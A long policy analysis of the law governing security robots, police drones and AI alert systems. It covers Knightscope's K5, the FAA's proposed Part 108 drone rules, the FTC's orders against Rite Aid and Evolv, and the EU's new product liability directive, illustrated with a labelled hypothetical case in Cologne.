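The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not cover alerts from a patrol robot that does not identify people. In the United States, few laws deal with security robots on the ground, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates those that fly. The FAA plans to let drones make routine flights without a licensed pilot, overseen by staff who may each supervise several drones at once.

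### What the K5 does alone

Knightscope's K5 robot patrols without anyone steering it. It maps its surroundings with a laser range finder and other sensors, stays inside a virtual boundary, and moves at up to three miles an hour. Its software flags events such as unusual noises or temperature changes. A guard elsewhere sees the alert and video, and can speak through the robot, send a colleague or call the police.

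*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a scale of autonomy. The K5 usually works at the end of that scale where a person sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, so the guard supervises what the robot reports more than how it moves.

In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. It bruised his leg and ran over his foot. His mother said the robot knocked him down and kept going, while Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it. The company called the collision an accident and apologised, and the shopping centre took its K5s out of service while it investigated.

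The shopping centre was the operator, but a remote guard could hardly have prevented the collision. At three miles an hour, a robot covers a metre in about three-quarters of a second, too little time for a guard to notice a child on a screen and press stop. The robot has to avoid people by itself, so the useful human check is a safety test before it goes on patrol.

US product liability law fits a physical injury like this better than a wrongful arrest. The family would still usually need to prove a defect, although some economists propose making manufacturers pay for robot accidents that happen even when everyone was careful. Collecting a large award could also be difficult. Knightscope lost $33.8 million in 2025 on revenue of $11.3 million, so the money would probably have to come from its insurer.

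In October 2019, a woman who saw a fight in a park in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on a K5 security robot, which reportedly told her to step out of the way. The police chief said the button was not yet connected to his department, which a test before the robot's first patrol could have revealed.

Knightscope claimed its robots had cut crime reports in Huntington Park by 46% and raised arrests by 27%. But Isaacs and colleagues note that the police chief could point to few arrests the robot had helped make. The robot may have deterred some crime, but no independent party had checked Knightscope's figures.

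### The K5 in the New York subway

In 2023, New York's police department put a 400-pound K5 security robot in the Times Square subway station. It had cameras and a help button, and Mayor Eric Adams promoted it as needing "no bathroom breaks, no meal breaks", according to the magazine Governing. Police officers accompanied the robot on its rounds. The department ended the trial in February 2024.

The trial therefore provided little evidence on remote supervision. An officer standing beside a robot can check its alerts by looking around, and can move a child out of its way. This is probably safer than remote supervision, but it removes most of the savings. Knightscope has charged about $7 an hour for a robot, which saves money only if the robot replaces some of a guard's time.

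Isaacs and colleagues report that the department was able to buy the K5 without a city council vote because it paid with money from civil asset forfeiture, the seizure of property that police link to crime.

Knightscope has since moved into human security work by acquiring Event Risk, a company that provides guards, in March 2026. If Knightscope supplies both the robot and the guard, blaming someone else's reviewer for a false alert will be as hard for it as it is for Omnilert in the Kenwood lawsuit.

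### Drones that answer emergency calls

Drones that fly to emergency calls have usually had a pilot, who may be miles away. Police in Chula Vista, California, started launching these drones from the roof of their headquarters in 2018. According to MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, the standard arrangement is for a specially trained operator, who is also an experienced first responder, to control the drone and its camera and brief the officers on their way.

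Isaacs and colleagues report that Chula Vista's police drones respond to the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for patrol cars. In one case, a caller reported a man waving a gun, and the drone operator saw that the gun was a lighter and told the officers. The police also closed nearly a quarter of the drone's calls without sending an officer. This spares people unnecessary encounters with police, but if the operator wrongly decides that nothing is happening, no officer will arrive to discover the mistake.

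The FAA's current rules for most commercial drones, Part 107, require a pilot or a network of observers to keep the aircraft in sight throughout the flight. Anyone flying further needs an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Isaacs and colleagues report that 225 police and other public agencies had one by 2023.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The table compares the two.

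| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for safety | The remote pilot | The company, through an operations supervisor |
| Who oversees the flight | The pilot, with the drone in sight | A flight coordinator, who intervenes if necessary |
| FAA pilot certificate | Required | Not required |
| Drones per person | One, without a waiver | No fixed number |

The operations supervisor would make sure that staff are trained and that flights comply with the rules. The flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft more directly and step in to keep the flight safe. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would consider, case by case, proposals to fly several drones at once.

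According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The law firm Pillsbury reports that an ordinary permit for "civic interest" work, a category that includes public safety, would limit the whole fleet to 25 drones. An operator with a larger fleet would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough FAA review.

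The FAA reasons that automation already does much of the pilot's job, writing that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* interprets the agency's proposal as allowing one person to supervise a fleet in some validated operations, but keeping one person per drone in others.

Making the company responsible should help people injured by a falling drone, since a company is more likely than a pilot to be able to pay. The proposal does much less for someone police stop because of what a drone's camera appeared to show. Operators would have to report losses of control, certain malfunctions and property damage above $500, but not that the person watching the video mistook a phone for a gun. They would still have to record each flight's purpose, path and assigned staff, which could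 help a claimant find out who was responsible for the flight.

Part 108 is not yet in force. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, and the agency sent one for White House review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, notes that the final rule's contents were not public, so the proposed roles and limits may have changed. The FAA missed the 7 December deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

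One unresolved dispute concerns what a supervisor can know about nearby aircraft. The proposal would require drones to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, but in some areas a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. The FAA reopened public comments on this issue in January 2026. AUVSI, a drone industry trade group, wants the agency to publish the rule because companies have planned around the deadline.

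### How many machines one person can supervise

Isaacs and colleagues cite a prediction that one officer could supervise dozens of patrol robots. Whether that is realistic depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long. If each machine sends *a* alerts an hour, each alert takes *m* minutes, and the supervisor can spend a share *u* of the hour on alerts, then:

Machines per supervisor = 60*u* ÷ (*a* × *m*)

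If each robot sends two alerts an hour and each alert takes three minutes to handle, one robot needs six minutes of attention an hour. A supervisor who did nothing else could in theory handle ten robots, but alerts arrive irregularly, so some must wait. The table shows the average wait before the supervisor opens an alert, assuming that alerts arrive independently and at random, and that the supervisor handles them one at a time in order, has no other duties and never tires.

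| Robots | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 23 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

An operator who wants an average wait under two minutes could assign this supervisor five robots. A real supervisor might manage fewer, because the airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study missed more when images came quickly.

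For the same person to supervise 24 robots and be busy only half the time, each robot could send only one alert every 2.4 hours. A manufacturer could reach that rate by improving the software or by making it ignore more events, and the supervisor's screen would look the same either way. If the software resolves 90% of events by itself, as Knightscope advertises, a robot that sends two alerts an hour has dismissed another 18 events in that hour. Without that filter, a single robot would occupy the supervisor full time.

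The operator should therefore have someone check a sample of the events the software dismissed. With five robots, the software would dismiss 90 events an hour. Reviewing a random 1% of them, at three minutes each, would add less than three minutes of work an hour. The reviewer would take a long time to find a rare threat in so small a sample, but could soon tell whether the software was routinely dismissing events that a guard would want to see.

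The calculation is different for emergency-call drones, because someone has to watch the video for the whole flight. If one person is responsible for five drones, and each flies for 12 minutes of every hour at random times, two or more will be in the air at once about 26% of the time. The drones may fly themselves safely, but the person can't properly watch two emergencies at once. A police force that used the FAA's flexibility to employ fewer coordinators might still need almost as many people to watch the cameras.

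Emergencies also tend to happen together. A storm or network failure could cut contact with all five drones at once, and the coordinator could deal with only one immediately. The other four would have to land or return by themselves. The number of drones a coordinator could safely oversee under the FAA's proposal would therefore depend heavily on how well the drones handle a failure without help. The operator can test this by cutting the link in a drill.

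### The Policing Project's proposals

Aviation rules do not cover where police send a robot or what they do with its video. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has drafted proposals to fill this gap. The central rule in its *Accountability* is that people should decide where a police robot patrols and how it treats the people it meets, though the robot could steer around obstacles by itself. The system would automatically log every human command, and only a human officer who had first given a name and agency could hold a conversation through the robot.

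Under the proposals, lawmakers would limit recording by specifying which data a robot may collect, how long police may keep it and which kinds of analysis they may run. The Policing Project's *Search* would require a warrant before a drone watches private property, except in an emergency. This is stricter than federal constitutional law. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to look into a backyard from a plane. The Policing Project argues that drones fly lower than planes, can be quieter and cost far less, so police could use them much more often.

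For each deployment, police would publish how they used the robot, the type of incident, the data and analysis involved, and the outcome, including any enforcement action. They would normally announce patrol locations in advance and give their reasons, so people could see whether robots were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Outside officials would audit compliance, independent bodies would test physical safety, and people harmed by violations could sue or go to an oversight body that could compensate them.

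The reporting rule would be more useful if it also required police to disclose how many alerts the robot raised and how many were false. Police would have to disclose the outcome of each deployment but not these figures, and without them the public could not work out what share of alerts were false.

Another proposal would require makers to be able to disable a robot that police use unlawfully. A maker could act faster than a court, but it would be judging its own customer and might lose the contract. This power would probably work better if a regulator could order the maker to use it.

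### Force and San Francisco's reversal

In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, after negotiations failed. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the city's police use robots to deliver deadly force in "extreme" cases, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on robot law. After a public outcry, the board reversed the decision within about a week.

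The Policing Project's *Force* goes further than San Francisco's final position. It calls for a moratorium on less-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones, and would bar police from using robots to physically threaten people or, with narrow exceptions, to touch them or block their way. It argues that police now face too little oversight and liability, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people.

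Supporters of armed robots argue that an officer at a safe distance has less reason to fear for their life, and so may be able to wait, negotiate or use a Taser where an officer in the room would shoot. Opponents fear that police will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen, and that the weapons could misfire or be taken over by hackers. Neither side has much evidence, because US police have not used a robot for lethal force since Dallas. A moratorium would prevent the harm that opponents fear, but it would also stop police from using an armed robot in the rare case where it could save a hostage.

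A person controlled the robot in Dallas, so a rule requiring human control would not have prevented the killing. Requiring elected politicians to approve police technology also has limits, since San Francisco's board approved a policy that it soon rejected. But the board voted in public, so residents could object before anyone was hurt, whereas New York's council had no vote on the K5.

### The case for relying on existing rules

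The Life Safety Alliance's *A Response to the Concerns of Civil Liberties Groups* (2025), written with two policing organisations, argues that fears about police drones are mostly speculative and that the Constitution, state laws, city ordinances and police policies already restrict their use. Minnesota lists nine situations in which police may use drones without a warrant and requires public reports. Illinois bans facial recognition on police drones, and Anchorage, Alaska, bans routine drone patrols. Nearly 90% of the 123 agencies with drones in a 2020 federal report had a written policy.

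These examples show that legislators can regulate drones without waiting for a national framework, and how much a person's protection depends on where they live. Isaacs and colleagues counted 20 states with laws on police drones in 2023, but found almost no regulation of ground robots. The Life Safety Alliance also relies on judges to exclude evidence that police obtain unlawfully, which does little to protect an innocent person who is stopped and never charged.

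A simpler option is to apply the rules for human officers to robots. Isaacs and colleagues support this for rules that protect the public, such as the requirement of a warrant to search a home. They are more doubtful about rules that give officers extra freedom because their work is dangerous. An officer may pat down a suspect for weapons to avoid being attacked, but someone controlling a robot from headquarters faces no such risk. The same reasoning weakens the case for qualified immunity, which courts justify partly by the need for officers to make quick decisions in danger.

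Most of these proposals and laws apply only to the police. A shopping centre was using the K5 that hit the boy in Palo Alto, so the Policing Project's rules on patrol locations, logs and audits would not have covered it. Aviation law avoids this gap by regulating both private and police drones, and a state could do the same for robots that patrol places open to the public.

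## Two US consumer-protection orders: Rite Aid and Evolv

Most US rules on police technology do not apply to shops and shopping centres, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law against them. In December 2023 the FTC acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over how it had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In November 2024 it acted against Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners that screen visitors for weapons, over what the company had said to sell them.

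### Unfair practices and deceptive ones

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The wording dates from 1938 and mentions no technology, so the FTC did not need a new law to apply it to face matching.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A business can therefore act unfairly without lying or intending harm.

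The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairness. Shoppers could not avoid the risk of a false accusation because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. The claim resembles one for negligence because much of the complaint lists reasonable precautions that Rite Aid failed to take. But no shopper had to find a lawyer or prove a personal loss, and one case could cover thousands of false alerts.

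Rite Aid had some warning, because seven months earlier the FTC had published a policy statement on how it would apply Section 5 to biometric data. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) presents the case as a sign of what businesses risk if they ignore the statement.

### How Rite Aid's alerts worked

The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid's watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people whom the company linked to shoplifting or other misconduct. Managers trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the watchlist pictures were blurry or badly lit, and some were taken by phone from a video screen.

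When the software matched a shopper to the list, it sent both pictures to employees' phones with an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert generally left out the similarity score, so a match that barely met the threshold looked the same as a near-perfect one. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw similarity scores were more cautious about borderline pairs.

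Employees were supposed to check the match by calling out the name on the watchlist, but most entries had no name. Their training lasted an hour or two at most and dealt mainly with how to use the software. Some employees also went beyond the instructions in the alert. When told to observe the shopper or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

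In one case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. Anyone who compared the two pictures could have caught this error, though better software would also have helped. In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

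### Where the false matches fell

Nobody knows how often the system was wrong, because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They still recorded thousands of false ones. The FTC found others by looking at where the alerts came from:

- More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list.
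- More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one person could hardly have caused both.
- One picture produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores.

Another picture, which a store in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July. More than 99% of the alerts came from in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts and marked all of them as bad matches, but the picture stayed on the list.

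Rite Aid could have prevented many of these errors without changing the software by comparing shoppers only with people listed by nearby stores. It would have missed a few thieves who travel, but a much shorter list would have produced far fewer false alerts, an effect the National Physical Laboratory found in its tests for British police.

About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the cameras. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low scores, which made them more likely to be false. As in London, testing only the software would not measure the effect of location.

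Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot programme, according to Supermarket News. The FTC says the pilot grew into a full deployment. It alleges that the practices continued for at least seven years and ended only when Rite Aid learned that press reports were imminent.

The FTC did not sue the two companies that supplied the software. The first company's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the second labelled each match "PROBABLE" and advised discretion. The FTC argued that these warnings should have led Rite Aid to test the software.

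### The order as a specification for continuous oversight

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed in February 2024, bans the company for five years from using facial recognition in its shops or online. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms derived from them.

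The order also sets conditions for any biometric security system the company uses, including facial recognition once the ban ends. Most of these conditions address a failure alleged in the complaint.

| Subject | Condition | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before use and every year, in realistic conditions, with error rates compared by race, sex, age and disability | No accuracy tests before or after installation |
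| Watchlist | A reasonable basis for each entry, image standards, and a monthly review to remove any picture linked to two or more errors | Poor pictures stayed active after hundreds of false alerts |
| Alerts | A record of any finding that an alert was wrong and of what staff did | No outcome for about two-thirds of alerts |
| Staff | Yearly training that covers automation bias, and removal of people who increase the risk | Brief training, mostly on using the software |
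| People flagged | Written notice of the alert and the action taken, and a reply to complaints within about five weeks | Secrecy |
| Management | A yearly report to the board, and shutdown if the company cannot control the risks | An internal presentation named only "media attention and customer acceptance" as a risk |

These conditions cover individual alerts, the operation of the system and the institution behind it. They are stricter than the EU AI Act in one respect, because they expressly require the operator to train its reviewers about automation bias. The order also counts missed detections as errors, so the company could not pass a test just by raising its threshold until the alerts stopped.

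The watchlist rule would have been too slow for Rite Aid's worst pictures, because a picture that produces 900 alerts in five days can cause most of its harm between monthly reviews. Software could automatically suspend an entry after the second bad match, and reviewers could then decide whether to restore it. Either approach works only if employees record their mistakes.

Under the shutdown rule, the company must stop using the system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are "likely to be accurate", or if it has reason to believe that errors risk serious harm and it cannot promptly remove that risk. If "likely" means that more than half of all alerts must be right, the Met's cameras would pass easily on their published figures. A gun detector with Omnilert's record in Baltimore County would probably fail, although the order covers only systems that use biometric data.

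The Rite Aid order is weakest on outside audit. Independent assessors must examine the company's data security every two years, but Rite Aid tests its own biometric systems and judges whether they are safe enough to keep. Its chief executive must certify compliance to the FTC each year. If the FTC relies on that certificate, it may learn of a problem only when a journalist or a wrongly accused shopper does.

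The order binds only Rite Aid. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved it, wanted other businesses to treat it as "a baseline", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). A competitor that ignored the order would not be in breach of anything until the FTC proved a new case, whereas a code like the one Britain plans for businesses could bind every shop from the start. Rite Aid went bankrupt for a second time in 2025 and closed its last stores that October, so no one will learn how the conditions work there.

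### Evolv and the stabbing in Utica

Evolv sold its scanners as a faster and more accurate replacement for metal detectors. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70%. Schools made up half of its business, and more than 800 schools used them.

The school district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on an Evolv system. Its board approved the purchase after the superintendent said the scanners would stop all weapons from entering the schools, according to the local radio station WIBX 950. The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that on 31 October 2022, a student who had brought a knife in past the scanners at Proctor High School stabbed 18-year-old Ehni Ler Htoo in the head, neck and back.

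Brian Nolan, who became acting superintendent, told Louisville Public Media (2023) that the system had also twice missed a state trooper's gun. The complaint against Evolv describes a scanner that missed an off-duty officer's gun but raised an alarm over a student's lunchbox, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. NBC Chicago found that stabbings had also happened at schools in Columbus, Ohio, and Buffalo, New York, after Evolv's scanners arrived.

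When Utica's officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. If that means half of the students who walked through set off a false alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to search 500 students every morning, and the scanner would save little time. Utica replaced the high school's scanners with metal detectors and bag scanners, which are slower, according to Education Week (2023).

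Nolan thought that Evolv had designed the product for stadiums, where the main fear is a gun and missing a knife matters less. A sensitivity setting that suits a stadium may therefore be wrong for a school, which is a reason to tell buyers about the trade-off. The FTC's central complaint was that Evolv's advertising implied customers did not have to make one.

In New York City's 2024 subway trial of the scanners, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms (4.3%) and found 12 knives and no guns, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF gives no count of missed weapons. If the 12 knives were the only correct alerts, about 91% of the alerts a responder had to deal with were false.

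The FTC's second allegation concerned a test report on Evolv's scanners, which the company had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings, and sponsored lunches at their conferences. The report may have mattered more than the advertising slogans, because a school official who distrusts a salesperson will look for independent tests.

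Htoo sued Evolv in 2023, alleging that the company had misrepresented its technology and was responsible for his stabbing (Louisville Public Media, *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors*, 2023). The FTC's case depended only on what Evolv had told its customers, not on whether it had caused the stabbing.

### Which schools could cancel

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the two main parts of the order against Evolv. The first permanently bars misleading claims about how well any of its products work. Evolv may still advertise detection rates or false alarm rates, but only with reliable evidence from qualified people who tested the product objectively. EFF overstates this restriction by describing it as a ban on making such claims at all.

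The second part gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts and owe nothing for the remaining years. A school qualified if it had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, unless it had:

- first run a pilot of at least 30 days
- bought 15 or more scanners
- bought and installed more scanners over 45 days after it began using the first ones

The exclusions for pilots and repeat orders make sense, since those schools had seen the scanners in use before they committed more money. The limit of 15 scanners is harder to justify. A district that bought 20 at once without a trial had no better information than one that bought five, and had more money at stake. Utica, which equipped 13 schools, would probably have been too large to qualify.

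Evolv Technology's *Evolv Announces Resolution of FTC Inquiry* (2024) estimates that schools could cancel contracts for about 237 scanners, 4% of those in use. These contracts had $10.5 million left to pay. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing. It said the case concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness.

That is true of the order, which lets Evolv keep selling the same scanner, but it is a generous reading of the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Evolv points to schools where its scanners have found guns. The company also holds a federal designation that limits its liability for some terrorist attacks.

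Some customers were satisfied with the scanners. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Michelle Cera and Sam Koppelman of Hunterbrook, a news outlet tied to an investment fund, reports that one school safety director planned to buy more. In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah district called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and reported that students were bringing fewer weapons. The district may be right, but if it counts only the weapons staff find, it cannot tell whether students are bringing fewer weapons or the scanners are missing them.

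### Why nobody received compensation

Neither order compensates the people whom staff wrongly accused or searched. The FTC brought both cases under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. For decades it also used that power to obtain refunds, until the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that an injunction does not include money. Section 19 allows refunds and the cancellation of contracts. But unless a business has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

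All five commissioners voted for the case against Evolv, but they disagreed about whether the FTC could let schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024) objected in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so the order rewrote them. In her view, releasing a school from future fees amounts to a refund, which *AMG* forbids. She doubted that the Supreme Court would let the FTC undo a car buyer's purchase of an extended warranty by calling the remedy an injunction, even if the dealer had misled the buyer.

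Ferguson thought the order was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority but within it. He reasoned that a customer can normally escape a contract that the seller obtained by misrepresentation, so Evolv would continue the deception each time it enforced such a contract. On this view, forbidding Evolv to collect future fees is an ordinary injunction. The order did not require Evolv to return what schools had already paid, as fully undoing the contracts would have.

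Ferguson's distinction between past and future payments seems sound, but it shows how little the FTC can do for people whose losses are already in the past. A school with three years left on its contract could save three years of fees, but a student who had been searched needlessly every morning could recover nothing, and the customer Evolv deceived was the school anyway. Rite Aid's shoppers were consumers themselves, but the FTC's complaint sought no compensation for them either, and the company was already bankrupt. The students and shoppers would have to bring their own lawsuits.

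### Police, and enforcement since 2025

Section 5 applies to people and companies engaged in commerce, so it gives the FTC no general power over police forces or public school districts. This leaves out the police response, when an error is most dangerous. In the Kenwood case, the FTC could ask whether Omnilert's advertising was truthful, but not whether the district had trained its principals or why officers arrived after the cancellation. In the Reno case, it could examine the casino's use of face matching but not the arrest that followed.

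In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against another maker, IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this, and the order bars such claims without reliable tests.

The agency's priorities then changed. Ferguson became chairman that month, and in March President Trump dismissed Bedoya. In July the White House asked the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review the agency's earlier orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

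This change seems less likely to affect cases like Evolv's than cases like Rite Aid's. Commissioners from both parties supported the complaint against Evolv, and a rule that advertisers need evidence is hard to describe as a burden on innovation. Only Democrats sat on the commission when it voted on Rite Aid, and that order sets detailed rules for how an operator must run its system. If the FTC brings only deception cases, it will check makers' claims but largely leave careless operators alone.

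State attorneys general can take up some of this work, because every state has a consumer protection law and many of these laws allow refunds or fines. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle privacy claims, some of them about collecting face and voice data without consent. That case did not concern security alerts, and consent rules do not require a match to be correct. A Texas law on AI, which the attorney general has enforced since January 2026, deals more directly with harmful uses, but its ban on discrimination requires intent. A shop that carelessly put error-prone cameras mostly in Black neighbourhoods would probably not violate that ban.

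## The EU's new product liability rules for software

The FTC's two orders compensated nobody. In the European Union, makers are strictly liable for injuries that their defective products cause, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies this liability to software. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive will help someone whom police injure after a false alert much more than someone whom they only handcuff.

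### Which products and which countries

The directive covers products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

A gun detector that a school installed in 2023 stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it so heavily that the law treats it as a new product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, version prepared for signature) explains in its preamble that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a modification. Adding weapon detection to a program that only counted people would probably qualify, but a routine update would not.

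Many countries are late in putting the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from the governing coalition. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. France, which is extending its trial of video analysis, had only a working group and consultations in August.

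In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private maker. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can. If that fails, the Court of Justice's ruling in *Francovich* (1991) may allow the claimant to bring a second lawsuit, against the state, for the loss its delay caused.

### An invented false alert in Cologne

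Suppose a school in Cologne, Germany, buys a cloud-based gun detector from a US company in 2027. The company also employs the reviewers who check the alerts. One evening in 2028, the software labels a folded umbrella a rifle, a reviewer forwards the alert, and a teacher calls the police. Officers pull 16-year-old Lena to the ground, breaking her wrist and her phone. She later develops post-traumatic stress disorder. The officers also handcuff her friend Jonas for half an hour but do not injure him.

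To win compensation from the maker, Lena has to show that its product was defective and that the defect caused damage the directive covers.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the school's computers or in the cloud, and the maker of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Because the maker in this case is in the United States, Lena can also sue the company that imported the software into the EU or the maker's authorised representative there. If she cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name either one or its own supplier. If the distributor does not do so within a month, it becomes liable itself.

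The maker might argue that an alert is only information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In *KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. But Lena's complaint is about the program that produced the alert, so this argument should fail.

Lena would find it harder to claim for the reviewers' mistakes, because the directive does not cover services as such. It does cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Lena could argue that the monitoring qualifies because no alert goes out without it. A court might decide that an analyst's judgement is not a digital service, and she would then have to sue the reviewers' employer for negligence. Human monitoring made Omnilert easier to sue over the Kenwood alert, but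 in Europe it could help a maker argue that the mistake happened outside its product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect a gun detector to be right every time, so one false alert is weak evidence of a defect. Lena would have a stronger case if she challenged the design, for example by showing that the software raises far more false alerts than similar products, or that people who receive an alert can easily miss its cancellation.

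A warning to check every alert would not protect the maker of an otherwise defective product. The preamble also treats a user's foreseeable lack of concentration as part of foreseeable use. Lena could argue that automation bias is just as foreseeable, and use the face-matching experiments to show that a maker should design for reviewers who sometimes trust the machine too much.

Someone harmed by a missed detection has a more direct argument, because courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. The preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. This would help a student in the position of Antonyous Henin, whom a gunman shot in Nashville after the detector raised no alert. It would not settle the case, because the maker could still argue that nobody can expect a camera to see a hidden gun.

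The directive allows compensation for the deaths and injuries that a missed gun can lead to, but not for the stop or search that usually follows a false alert. A maker that wanted only to reduce its liability might therefore make its system more sensitive and accept more false alerts. Buyers would have to resist this by setting a limit on false alerts in the contract.

### Evidence and presumptions

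Lena cannot see the maker's test results or logs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The maker may also have to compile new documents from its records, such as a table of false alerts by lighting and threshold.

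The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The AI Act's duties could serve as the safety rule in a case about face matching, but probably not in Lena's case, because they do not seem to cover gun detectors. An obvious malfunction is also hard to prove. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, whereas a maker would call mistaking an umbrella for a rifle an ordinary error.

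Lena's best option may be a separate presumption for complex cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works. German courts normally demand much stronger proof, so this could decide the case. The maker can still rebut any of these presumptions, for example with tests showing that the software performs well in similar conditions.

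The disclosure rule applies only between the claimant and the defendant. At Kenwood, much of the important evidence concerned what the principal and the police did after the cancellation, and their employers held it. If Lena sues only the maker, she will have to use other German rules to get similar records from the school and the police.

### Which harms count

| Harm | Can it support a claim under the directive? |
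|---|---|
| Lena's broken wrist | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| Her post-traumatic stress disorder | Yes, if doctors recognise and certify it |
| Her broken phone | Yes, unless she used it only for work |
| Her pain and suffering | Yes, as far as national law allows |
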